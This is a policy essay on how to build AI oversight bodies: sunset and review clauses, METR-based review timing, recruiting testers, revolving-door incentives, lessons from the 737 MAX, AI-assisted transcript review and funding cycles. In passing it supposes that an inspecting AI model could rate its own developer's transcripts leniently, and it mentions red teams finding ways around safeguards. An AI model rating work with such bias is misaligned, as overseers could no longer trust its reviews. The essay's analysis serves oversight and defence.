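Congress used an end date to close the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided what American airlines could charge and where they could fly. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended the board's control over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over fares a year later, and it closed the agency on January 1, 1985. The Department of Transportation took over most of the remaining work, such as subsidized flights to small towns. The board's chairman, the economist Alfred Kahn, had supported deregulation. Congress had already decided that the board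 should go, and the date gave airlines and staff six years to prepare. The case therefore provides good evidence for winding an agency down in stages, but little evidence about using a sunset clause to find out whether an agency is still needed.

Since 1977, Texas law has given most state agencies an end date, which the legislature usually extends by twelve years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) describes the procedure. The agency evaluates itself, then the commission's staff investigate it and publish a report. The commission, which consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, holds a hearing and votes on recommendations. If the legislature doesn't then pass a bill to continue the agency, the agency has up to a year to finish its business and close. In late 2025 the review schedule covered 134 bodies.

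Few agencies close after a sunset review. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews, which led to the abolition of 42 agencies and programs, or 7 percent. Another 54 ended with their work transferred or merged. The commission credits the process with $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue, and with $17 for every dollar spent on the commission since 1985, though these are its own figures. Most of the effect probably comes from changes to agencies that survive.

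An end date also gives power to anyone who can hold up the renewal. In 2017 the Texas legislature finished its regular session without renewing five agencies, including the board that licenses doctors. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state senate, had held back the bill that would have renewed them in order to force a special session on other subjects, such as which public bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called the session, and the legislature renewed the agencies.

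Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a harder case, because the government considers it indispensable. It lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, which also captures messages that Americans exchange with them. Congress passed it in 2008 with an end date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Critics used the renewals to demand that agents get a warrant before searching the collection for Americans' messages, and in 2024 that proposal failed in the House in a 212-212 tie. The renewal that followed tightened the rules for FBI searches but also widened the range of companies that have to help with collection.

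In April 2026, a five-year and an 18-month renewal of the surveillance law both failed, and Congress extended it for less than two weeks (Michigan Public, 2026). Congress then extended it again, to June 12 (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). The House rejected another extension after that, and the law lapsed for the first time.

Surveillance continued after the law lapsed because the statute lets collection run until a court's yearly approval of the program expires. Companies still had to hand over data, according to *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026). The court's approval lasts until March 17, 2027, nine months after the law's formal end date.

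In November, supporters planned to attach a renewal of Section 702 to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, before the newly elected Congress took office. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, a longtime critic of the program, had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

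The end date has forced Congress to keep debating a secret program that it might otherwise have left alone. But after eighteen years of debate, Congress had not settled the question of warrants, and the program did not stop immediately when the law first lapsed. A law for AI would have to state whether orders issued before an end date remain in force after it.

### Scrutiny or regular leverage

Researchers disagree about the effects of repeated expiry deadlines. The law professor Jacob Gersen argued in 2007 that temporary laws suit newly recognized risks, because legislators can act on early information and decide again when they know more. The tax scholar Rebecca Kysar objected that expiring tax provisions let lawmakers extract support from the same lobbyists at each renewal. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times and made it permanent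 only in 2015, so companies that relied on it had a reason to lobby for more than thirty years.

The American states tried sunsets on a large scale, with discouraging results. Thirty-six had passed sunset laws by 1981, and about a third of those had repealed or suspended them by 1990, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney. Legislators complained that the reviews took a lot of time and closed few agencies. Texas has kept its system, perhaps partly because it has a permanent review staff. But the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that special interests use bills that have to pass to expand government, and wants to remove the pressure to pass them.

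None of this evidence comes from a controlled test. Legislatures choose which laws to make temporary, often because the laws are already controversial, so a temporary law may get more debate because of the controversy rather than the deadline. Still, both sides accept that a deadline leads people to renegotiate. Mostly organized interests can afford to take part every time, and in AI these include a few companies with enormous sums at stake.

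Political rivals can also compete to control a review. In 2012 the American government set fuel-economy targets for cars through 2025 and promised a review partway through. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report, records an expectation that the review would be politically difficult because oil prices had fallen so far. In January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration, the Environmental Protection Agency finished its part of the review early and kept the targets. Fifteen months later, under President Trump, the same agency reached the opposite conclusion. The review took place as promised, but its result depended heavily on who was in office.

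### How often to look again

A legislature that chooses a review date is also choosing how much change it will tolerate in between. If an ability doubles every *d* months, then over a gap of *T* months it grows by a factor of

*G* = 2^(*T*/*d*)

METR's latest estimate of *d*, the doubling time for AI time horizons, is 3.6 months, down from 7 months in its March 2025 estimate. A value of 24 months can represent a marked slowdown.

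| Time between reviews | *d* = 3.6 | *d* = 7 | *d* = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 years | 1,000-fold | 35-fold | 3-fold |
| 5 years | 100,000-fold | 380-fold | 6-fold |
| Gap that allows fourfold growth | 7 months | 14 months | 4 years |

The last row comes from solving for *T*. Fourfold growth is two doublings, so a body that can tolerate that much has to review its rules every 2*d* months.

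All these figures extrapolate a trend in one measure, which covers mostly software tasks. A 100,000-fold rise from 27 hours would mean tasks that take about 1,400 years of full-time work, which nobody could test, and it would not mean that models had become 100,000 times as dangerous. The formula is more useful for comparing review schedules than for predicting AI progress. A five-year cycle like the one for air quality is far too slow unless that progress slows sharply.

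If replacing a rule after its review takes another *L* months, the old rule stays in force for *T* + *L* months, and the body has to keep that total below 2*d*. The European Union's 2026 amendment to its AI Act took about eight months from proposal to law, which is quick for legislation. At the fastest rate in the table, 2*d* is just over seven months, so a legislature working at that speed would miss the fourfold target even if it reviewed its rules constantly. In fast periods, somebody other than the legislature therefore has to be able to change the numbers.

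Founders could require a review whenever the time horizon had quadrupled since the last one, rather than on fixed dates. Over ten years, this would mean about 17 reviews at the fastest rate, eight at the middle one and two at the slowest, with none during a plateau. A fixed seven-month calendar would require 17 in every case, and staff would soon treat most of them as a formality.

Triggers depend on measurement, however. Because the trend is more reliable than any one model's time horizon, the body should measure the fourfold rise across several developers' models. Even then, the trigger would miss a jump in a single field, such as the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026. If testers lose their funding or their access to models, the trigger may never go off.

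The political scientist Kenneth Oye, one of McCray's co-authors, told the IRGC conference that regulators often need clearly defined trigger events before the public will accept a reform. This supports naming some events in the law, such as a serious incident or a newly confirmed dangerous ability. A sensible clause would start a review after any such event, after a fourfold rise in the trend, or two years after the last review, whichever came first. The two-year limit would still prompt a review if the measure of the trend failed. Outsiders should be able to go to court if the body ignores any of these triggers.

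### The EU AI Act's reviews

The EU's AI Act relies on review clauses, most of them in Article 112. Each year the European Commission has to consider whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2, 2028, it has to report on several parts of the Act and on whether its AI Office has enough powers and resources. It then has to report on the whole Act by August 2029 and on enforcement by August 2031. The reports on parts of the Act and on the whole Act repeat every four years.

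Lawmakers have already changed the Act substantially without waiting for those reports. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards were late. Rules for sensitive uses such as hiring were delayed from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

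The Commission wanted to tie the start of these rules to the readiness of the standards. Parliament and the Council rejected this in favor of fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but lawmakers may have to change them again if the standards are still not ready.

The amendment left the review dates unchanged, so the 2028 reports are due on the day the rules for AI in products begin to apply, and only eight months after the rules for sensitive uses do. The Commission will therefore have plenty to report about preparation for the rules but very little about their effects.

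The first compulsory review of the whole Act, including the duties on frontier model developers, comes five years after the Act took effect, long enough for 100,000-fold growth at METR's latest rate. However, the Commission can adjust the compute threshold at any time through a delegated act. That power lasts five years but renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. Although the time limit resembles a sunset clause, it works as a review clause, which is reasonable for a power that keeps the law up to date.

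The European reviews include the commitment in McCray and colleagues' definition but little of the systematic effort to gather evidence. National authorities must supply information on request, and the AI Office must develop a method for assessing risk, but Article 112 sets up no research program like the one on particles. The Commission also evaluates the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, so assessors and decision-makers are not clearly separate. Parliament or a member government can sue if a report is late, but a campaign group probably cannot, because EU law gives private parties much narrower rights to challenge a failure to act.

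The yearly review may have had some effect. In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The amending law refers to the duty to keep the list of banned practices under review. But the January scandal over Grok, a chatbot that had produced such images in large numbers, probably did more to cause the ban.

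### The three-year limit in the American draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act. It would preempt, or override, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The preemption would end three years after enactment to force Congress to stay engaged as the technology changes, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

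The three-year limit is partly a response to an earlier defeat. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The shorter limit did not satisfy every critic. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from dealing with new harms (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

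DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the duties to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo outside audits would end after three years, as would the preemption. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* shows that the draft would establish CAISI permanently in statute but authorize its funding only for 2027 to 2029.

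If Congress then did nothing, developers would lose their protection from state laws, and the public would lose the federal duties. State laws such as California's SB 53 could apply again if the states had not repealed them and still had the staff to enforce them. Developers would probably have the stronger reason to seek a renewal, which would give safety advocates bargaining power. That advantage depends on the preemption and the federal duties expiring together. If Congress renewed only the preemption, as part of a must-pass bill, no federal or state duties would apply to model development.

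In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years. It then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016 as part of a customs bill. The deadline had some effect, since the ban lapsed for about a year from late 2003, but states that had expected a temporary restriction ended up with a permanent one.

Over three years, growth would be about 1,000-fold at METR's latest rate and threefold under the slowdown. The draft partly addresses this by letting the Secretary of Commerce update key definitions by rule. A more basic problem is that the duties and the preemption would end on a fixed date, regardless of how far AI had advanced. Congress could be debating renewal during a sudden advance, or during a plateau when few members saw a need for it. The draft could reduce that risk by keeping the federal duties in force for a year after the preemption lapsed.

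### What should expire

Broad emergency powers are the best candidates for sunset clauses. Officials are tempted to use them for other purposes, and a legislature that granted them in a panic should have to vote again when it is calmer. Renewal should require a separate vote, well before the powers expire, so that nobody can trade it for something unrelated. The powers could still lapse at a dangerous moment, so the narrow power to hold back a particular model on the basis of published findings should be permanent, with a time limit on each use.

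Technical thresholds should expire as well, because they tend to stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told the IRGC conference about rules that required extra metal in cast parts to allow for poorly understood casting methods. Engineers now understand casting well, but the rules still require the extra metal.

If a law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and that threshold expires, the law covers nothing. The statute can avoid this gap by setting a replacement in advance. For example, a threshold aimed at a particular dangerous ability could fall tenfold after a year unless the oversight body published evidence for another figure. Developers would then have a reason to supply evidence for a higher threshold, and the body could not keep an outdated one by doing nothing. The reduction would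 need to be chosen carefully, because too large a cut would bring many harmless models under the law.

The body itself should not expire. American agencies have been most at risk of closure in roughly the years when a first sunset would normally fall. An end date would also encourage developers to wait instead of complying, and discourage experts from joining. If the date came during a plateau in AI progress, the legislature might close the body just before it was needed.

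Permanent agencies can survive long after they stop being useful, as the Interstate Commerce Commission did. Regular reviews by outsiders, which the legislature must debate while the body keeps operating, would address much of this risk. If the reviewers found that the body had outlived its purpose, the legislature could close it in stages, as Congress did with the Civil Aeronautics Board.

Access to information should be permanent for most purposes too. Inspectors need to compare new models with older ones, and they cannot recover records that a developer deleted during a lapse. But Section 702 is also a power to obtain information, and its critics have good reasons for wanting it to expire. Test results and lists of training runs are about companies, while a developer's logs can contain millions of private conversations. A legislature could make access to the company records permanent but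 put a sunset on any power to search users' conversations, and have existing search orders end on the same date.

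## Recruiting and keeping expert staff

Permanent access to company records is of little use to an oversight body if its inspectors cannot understand them. The body needs people who can test AI models, people who can attack and defend computer systems, and specialists in particular dangers, such as biological weapons. It also needs lawyers to write orders that courts will uphold, inspectors to compare a company's reports with its logs, and economists to estimate what a delay would cost and how firms might get around a rule.

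Knowledge of how to test models goes out of date fastest. In May 2026, METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the best models, and by November it was using harder tasks. Security knowledge goes out of date almost as quickly, because a trick for getting past a model's safeguards often stops working once the developer learns of it. Legal knowledge and economists' methods usually last for years. An inspector who can interview a reluctant employee or notice a gap in records may use those skills for a whole career. An oversight body therefore has to renew its testers' skills constantly, but it can keep lawyers and inspectors for decades.

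### The three bodies in 2026

Britain has the largest technical team of the three. The AI Security Institute has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advertisement *Director AISI*. Most technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to another of its advertisements, *Misuse Red Team*. At the top level, £74,605 of that is ordinary salary and £70,395, almost half the total, is a special allowance for technical skill, paid as an exception to the normal scale. The director's post offered £100,000 to £162,500.

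The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. But according to its *Careers* page, the highest security clearance usually requires at least ten years of recent residence in Britain. Foreign researchers can therefore join quickly but may be unable to work on the most secret findings.

The UK AI Security Institute's leadership has changed quickly. In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced the founding director, who had been promoted within the government (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). Beaumont returned to GCHQ the next summer, and Henry de Zoete, an adviser who had helped to set up the institute, took over (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026). Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the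 end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office. Geoffrey Irving is no longer chief scientist. The institute kept some of its experience because Leung and de Zoete had both been involved from early on.

CAISI is much smaller than the British institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in summer 2026, reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff, which implies that CAISI has at most about 65. Federal rules cap most government salaries at just under $200,000. CAISI has used guest researchers and worked with nonprofits, but its own employees must be American citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco. By September 30, the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). When NIST updated *Careers at CAISSI*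 that day, none of the center's six teams was hiring.

The first director of NIST's AI testing center, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February 2025, when NIST itself had no permanent head (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the center, but replaced him with Chris Fall before the hiring process was complete (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Transformer reports that the White House forced the change after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director took on the job alongside his own (MeriTalk). In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House (Reuters, 2026, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

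NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, has been shrinking too. It lost more than 700 positions in about a year, a laboratory director there told CyberScoop in early 2026. In 2025, the administration reportedly planned to fire all of NIST's probationary employees, who are mostly recent recruits (Lawfare). Such firings are legally easy, but they do the most damage to a young office that has just hired people with current skills.

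CAISI still has some highly regarded researchers, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's language models. Yet Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The difference in staff numbers may partly explain this, but developers choose which findings the documents include.

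Less is known about staffing at the EU AI Office. The European Commission planned for more than 140 staff and reported more than 125 in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists. The Office opened in 2024 under Lucilla Sioli, a career Commission official, and began looking for a lead scientific adviser that winter. Many of its specialists are contract agents, on a pay scale of roughly €50,000 to €100,000 a year before allowances. The Commission can generally employ them for no more than six years. Winter and Bullock want the EU to shorten its hiring process and resist pressure to balance staff by nationality.

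### How much of the pay gap to close

Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. The British institute pays its most senior technical staff about a fifth of that, and the American pay cap is similar. Paying 100 technical staff $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, more than the British institute's budget of £66 million. Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn so much, and sees an industry body as a way around the limit.

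Britain's experience suggests that a public body can recruit good people without matching industry pay. Technical staff at the AI Security Institute include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute offers them early access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power, and freedom to publish. These benefits can disappear much faster than a salary scale can change. CAISI's researchers lost the ability to publish their assessments in June 2026, and Transformer reports that the evaluations they ran on Anthropic's models that month seem to have had little influence on the government's decision. People who took a large pay cut to influence policy have little reason to stay if nobody uses their work.

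### The parts of a staffing pipeline

Exempting a body from the civil-service pay scale is the quickest way to attract experienced engineers. The Securities and Exchange Commission lost about a third of its staff between 1998 and 2000, and in 2002 Congress let it match the higher pay of banking regulators. Departures then fell, although the dot-com crash had also made private jobs scarcer. Higher pay can cause resentment among colleagues on the ordinary scale. It also brings in people who may own shares in their former employers that are worth far more than any public salary. They should have to sell those shares or stay out of every decision that could affect their value, including decisions about rival developers, because a strict order against a rival could raise the share price.

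Oversight bodies can also recruit through scholarships, though this takes longer. The American CyberCorps program pays for students' training in computer security, and they then work for the government for as long as it supported them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest something similar for AI evaluators. Graduates would arrive without ties to a developer, but some of what they learned in their first year would be outdated by their last. The government also has to have jobs for them. When it froze hiring in 2025, some CyberCorps graduates could not find qualifying jobs and risked having to repay their scholarships. The rules for an AI version should stop developers from funding the scholarships or paying what a graduate would owe for leaving government early.

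Fixed terms of three to five years would bring in testers with recent skills, and some researchers will accept lower pay if they know when it will end. Britain expects its new director to stay for at least three years, although the commitment is not binding. But people in their last year are likely to be looking for their next job. American federal employees must already withdraw from matters involving a company they are negotiating with for work. Senior bank examiners also have to wait a year before joining a bank they examined, and a similar rule would suit AI testers. However, someone who could earn $1 million a year elsewhere would lose the equivalent of five years of a $200,000 salary by waiting a year unpaid, so the body should pay its former testers while they wait.

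Companies can also lend their employees to the body, which is called secondment. Secondees bring knowledge of the newest methods that only the companies have. But a secondee expects to return to the company, and may learn its rivals' secrets in the meantime. Thomas would put secondees on the committees that draft technical rules and leave testing and audits to full-time staff. Nguyen and colleagues would have companies lend people to build shared testing tools. Secondees should not test any developer's model, since they have reason to go easy on their employer and be hard on its competitors.

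Winter and Bullock would also create a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency, such as a sudden jump in AI ability. This would cost little in quiet periods. The experts would need security clearances in advance, and the body should record their employers and shareholdings then too, because it would have no time to check during a crisis.

A licensed profession would make expertise less dependent on any one employer. Thomas would require developers to name safety officers, who could need a license to sign off on evaluations. An officer who signed a false report could lose the license, and one who resigned over a dangerous release could use the license to work at another company. A group of officers from all the companies could warn the industry body's board directly. Deciding what to examine officers on would be difficult because AI testing has no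 settled methods. They would have to pass a test on current models every year or two to keep their licenses. Developers should not control the examination, because they could use it to exclude critics and smaller competitors.

The body needs a core of permanent staff. If 30 percent of staff leave each year, only about 17 percent of today's staff will remain after five years, compared with 59 percent if 10 percent leave each year. Permanent staff remember why the body set a threshold where it did, which company was slow to produce its logs, and which test gave false alarms. They may also become attached to old methods, or to the people they inspect, as happened at the Interstate Commerce Commission. Inspectors should therefore move between companies every few years. Permanent jobs are most useful for inspection, law and record-keeping, and the body can fill most testing posts with people on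 renewable terms.

### What the revolving door does to decisions

The movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate is called the revolving door. The usual fear is that officials favor a company that might hire them. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners approved more applications from firms that later hired them, and were also more generous to other likely employers. Other inventors later cited these patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had let through weaker ones. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, reports a similar bias among credit-rating analysts, who inflated the ratings of their future employers.

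An official can also attract employers by being strict, because companies and law firms want people who understand the rules and can win difficult cases. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues tested this in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), following 336 SEC lawyers through 284 cases of misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher while in government, based on measures such as the money recovered. However, lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

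The type of work may explain much of this difference. An SEC case is public, has an opponent and ends in a visible result, so other lawyers can see who did it well. A patent examiner makes many routine decisions that few outsiders read. AI testing currently looks more like patent work, because testers operate under confidentiality agreements and a lenient choice of test may leave no visible trace. The body could make it harder for testers to do favors by having two people sign each judgment and by repeating a random sample of tests with a different team. Where confidentiality allows, it should also publish results under the testers' names, so they can build a reputation for finding serious problems.

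A complete ban on leaving for industry would remove this incentive to be strict and would discourage many people from joining. Staffing also depends on the state of the industry. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more American bank regulators left for private jobs during booms. If AI follows that pattern, an oversight body will lose the most people when progress is fast and it needs them most, so a plateau in progress would be a good time to recruit.

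### The FAA and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on manufacturers' employees to check much of an aircraft's design on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that doing all this work itself would require about 10,000 more staff. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing chose, paid and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. The FAA office that supervised these employees, who numbered about 1,500, had fewer than 50 people.

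Two of the new aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from one sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing originally designed MCAS to make small corrections in unusual high-speed maneuvers. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail's control surface about four times as far. FAA staff who had assessed the earlier version did not receive complete information about the new one.

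The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who represented the agency. A House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

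Some inquiries blamed delegation, but advisers appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and should keep using manufacturers' employees. The advisers reviewed the system as a whole, though, while the House investigators had Boeing's internal messages, which gave them better evidence of how those employees were treated.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts for it and assign its own specialists to advise them. It must also review a manufacturer's critical safety assumptions before delegating work that depends on them. Manufacturers have to disclose systems like MCAS and face penalties for interfering with the employees' work. An expert panel created by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing, which still employed the people checking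 its work, had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The clearest lesson for AI is that a body that delegates testing to developers needs enough experts of its own to recognize what it should not delegate. Developers should have to report any change to a model after its assessment, because the change could make the model more dangerous, as happened with Boeing's MCAS flight-control software. The body should approve the company employees who test on its behalf, speak to them without their managers present, and have a say in any decision to dismiss them or cut their pay.

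The FAA could reasonably delegate checks on seats, wiring or familiar structures because its engineers had decades of stable knowledge about how these fail and what a good test looks like. Delegation went badly wrong with a new feature whose importance few people at the agency understood. Most of what an oversight body needs to examine in frontier models is new, so it can safely delegate less. But repeating a developer's test on a copy of the model costs far less than repeating a flight-test program, so the body could let companies run many routine tests and then rerun a random selection itself.

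### Using AI in place of scarce staff

AI can do much of the work that an oversight body cannot hire enough people to do. Anthropic's August search left 9.2 million flagged transcripts for Claude to review. At five minutes each, human review would have taken more than 400 working years. The British institute's red team, which looks for ways around models' safeguards, is already developing ways for language models to do this automatically. The institute has also released Inspect, a free toolkit for running evaluations, which makes it easier to repeat a test on many models.

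Staff still have to check the AI's work, and sampling can mislead them when problems are rare. Suppose an AI reviewer clears 9.2 million transcripts, and staff reread 3,000 of them at random without finding a mistake. They can then be about 95 percent confident that the reviewer wrongly cleared fewer than 1 in 1,000, because the upper limit is roughly 3/*n* for a sample of *n*. That still allows for up to 9,200 missed cases. Random checks can show that a reviewer is good enough for common problems, but staff also need to test it with staged incidents for rare and serious ones.

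The best models for this work usually come from the companies under inspection. A developer could withdraw its model, raise the price or change the model's behavior in an update, and the model might rate transcripts from its own developer too leniently. If inspectors ran the model on the developer's computers, the developer could also learn confidential details about a competitor. Governments can also interrupt access. When export controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026, any inspector who relied on them would have lost them within hours.

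An oversight body can limit this dependence by using models from at least two developers and never relying on a company's model alone to judge that company. It should also keep an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. Such a model may be months behind the best, but no supplier can switch it off or alter it. The British institute is well placed to do this because it has priority access to government supercomputers.

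Automation also lets the body manage with fewer staff to read logs and run standard tests, but the body still needs experts who can tell when the AI is wrong. People usually learn this by doing the routine work themselves, so if AI takes over all of it, the body will have no way to train new experts. Junior staff should therefore review some cases without AI, and the body should compare their findings with the AI's. This would also show how much work the staff could do if a supplier cut off their access to AI.

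## Steady funding and priorities through hype and disappointment

A legislature can suddenly cut an oversight body's funding. The risk is greatest when the public has lost interest in AI or has decided that experts exaggerated its dangers. A sudden rush to fund oversight also causes problems, because money granted in a panic tends to go to whatever was in the news.

### How attention reaches a regulator

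In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs called the rise and fall of public concern the issue-attention cycle. At first, experts know about a problem but the public ignores it. A dramatic event then alarms people, who expect a quick solution. Their enthusiasm weakens as they learn what the solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest declines, usually as another issue takes over, and the problem is then neglected for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

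Downs noticed that agencies founded during the alarm often keep working after the public has moved on, which is a reason to set up a permanent body while people still care. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the cycle on US government organizations and found that the government created and changed organizations in a policy area most often when public concern peaked or just afterwards. It usually later replaced the organizations it had first set up. The American AI testing center, which has had three names since 2023, loosely fits this pattern.

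Funding responds to attention with a delay. American agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. An agency that decided in December 2026 that it needed more cryptographers could have to wait until October 2028 for the money. At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons would grow nearly 70-fold in the meantime. Priorities can change much faster than budgets. If legislators question the head of an oversight body about one alarming story, the head can move testers to it the same week, and their work on less newsworthy dangers stops.

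Downs thought the issue-attention cycle, in which public interest in a problem surges and then fades, applied to problems that most people do not suffer from directly and that soon stop being exciting. AI may not fade from view in this way because it keeps producing news, so an oversight body may have to operate through several short cycles instead of one long one.

### The Lighthill report

Britain lost much of its AI research capacity after one critical report by James Lighthill, a Cambridge expert on fluid dynamics. Brian Flowers, who ran the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, had asked Lighthill to help him decide which AI projects to support. The AI pioneer John McCarthy noted in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field.

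In the report, published in 1973, Lighthill supported work on automation and on computer models of the brain. He was much more critical of the research meant to connect the two, especially on robots. Programs of the time often solved a problem by searching through possible moves, and the number of possibilities grows very rapidly as the problem gets bigger, so methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones.

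The council cut its support, and AI research continued mainly at a few universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex. Large-scale government funding returned only in 1983, after Japan announced an ambitious computing program. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, completed a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978 and moved to the United States after struggling to find money in Britain.

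Lighthill may get too much of the blame. Agar, in *What is science for?* (2020), argues that the council steered the supposedly independent review at the start, and that Lighthill had always believed the best research stays close to practical problems. Edinburgh was also pressing the council to buy an expensive American computer, according to an overview that accompanies a copy of the *Lighthill Report*.

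Lighthill was largely right about the robots of 1972, but Britain's Science Research Council treated his judgment of existing methods as a reason to shrink the groups most likely to notice better ones, and rebuilding took about a decade. An AI oversight body could face similar cuts during a plateau, because an accurate report that models had stopped improving would give a finance ministry a good argument for closing the testing teams. Some British researchers could keep teaching until the money returned, but testers without a budget would probably go to work for AI companies.

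### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, largely because members were tired of depending on the White House for technical advice. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, its budget grew from $2 million for 1974 to $21.3 million for 1995, though adjusted for inflation it peaked in 1992. Congress capped its staff at 143 from 1985, and outside contractors did much of the work. Over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents.

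By 1977 the office's founding director had resigned, a *New York Times* columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the office over, and the board's Republican vice chair had quit (Federation of American Scientists, *Demand is the Hard Part*, 2026). The board then stopped choosing staff and expert panels. John Gibbons, the director from 1979, kept the office out of partisan fights by setting out options without recommending any. In 1984 the office refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a critical paper on missile defense.

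In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to shrink the government, starting with Congress itself. The office cost $22 million out of a legislative budget of $2.4 billion, and Senate leaders were looking for $200 million in cuts, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP, 1995). Closing the office would supply 11 percent of those cuts, even though it took less than 1 percent of the budget. Congress gave it $3.6 million to shut down.

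Explanations differ on why so few members of Congress defended the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) attributes this to the office's neutrality, which earned it few enemies but no supporters willing to fight for it. Granger Morgan, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who once worked at the office, thinks its prominent work on missile defense got it into trouble (quoted in Duffany, *Bring back the OTA*, 2025). Both explanations can be right, since a few determined opponents can defeat many mild admirers. Even Representative Ron Packard, who led the case for closure in the House, admitted that the office had "done a good job".

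The design of the office probably mattered more than its tone. Only committee chairs, the board and the director could start an assessment. Reports could take 18 months or longer, and many came out after Congress had voted on the issue. Packard could plausibly argue that other agencies did similar work, and few of the members voting knew from experience how the office's work differed.

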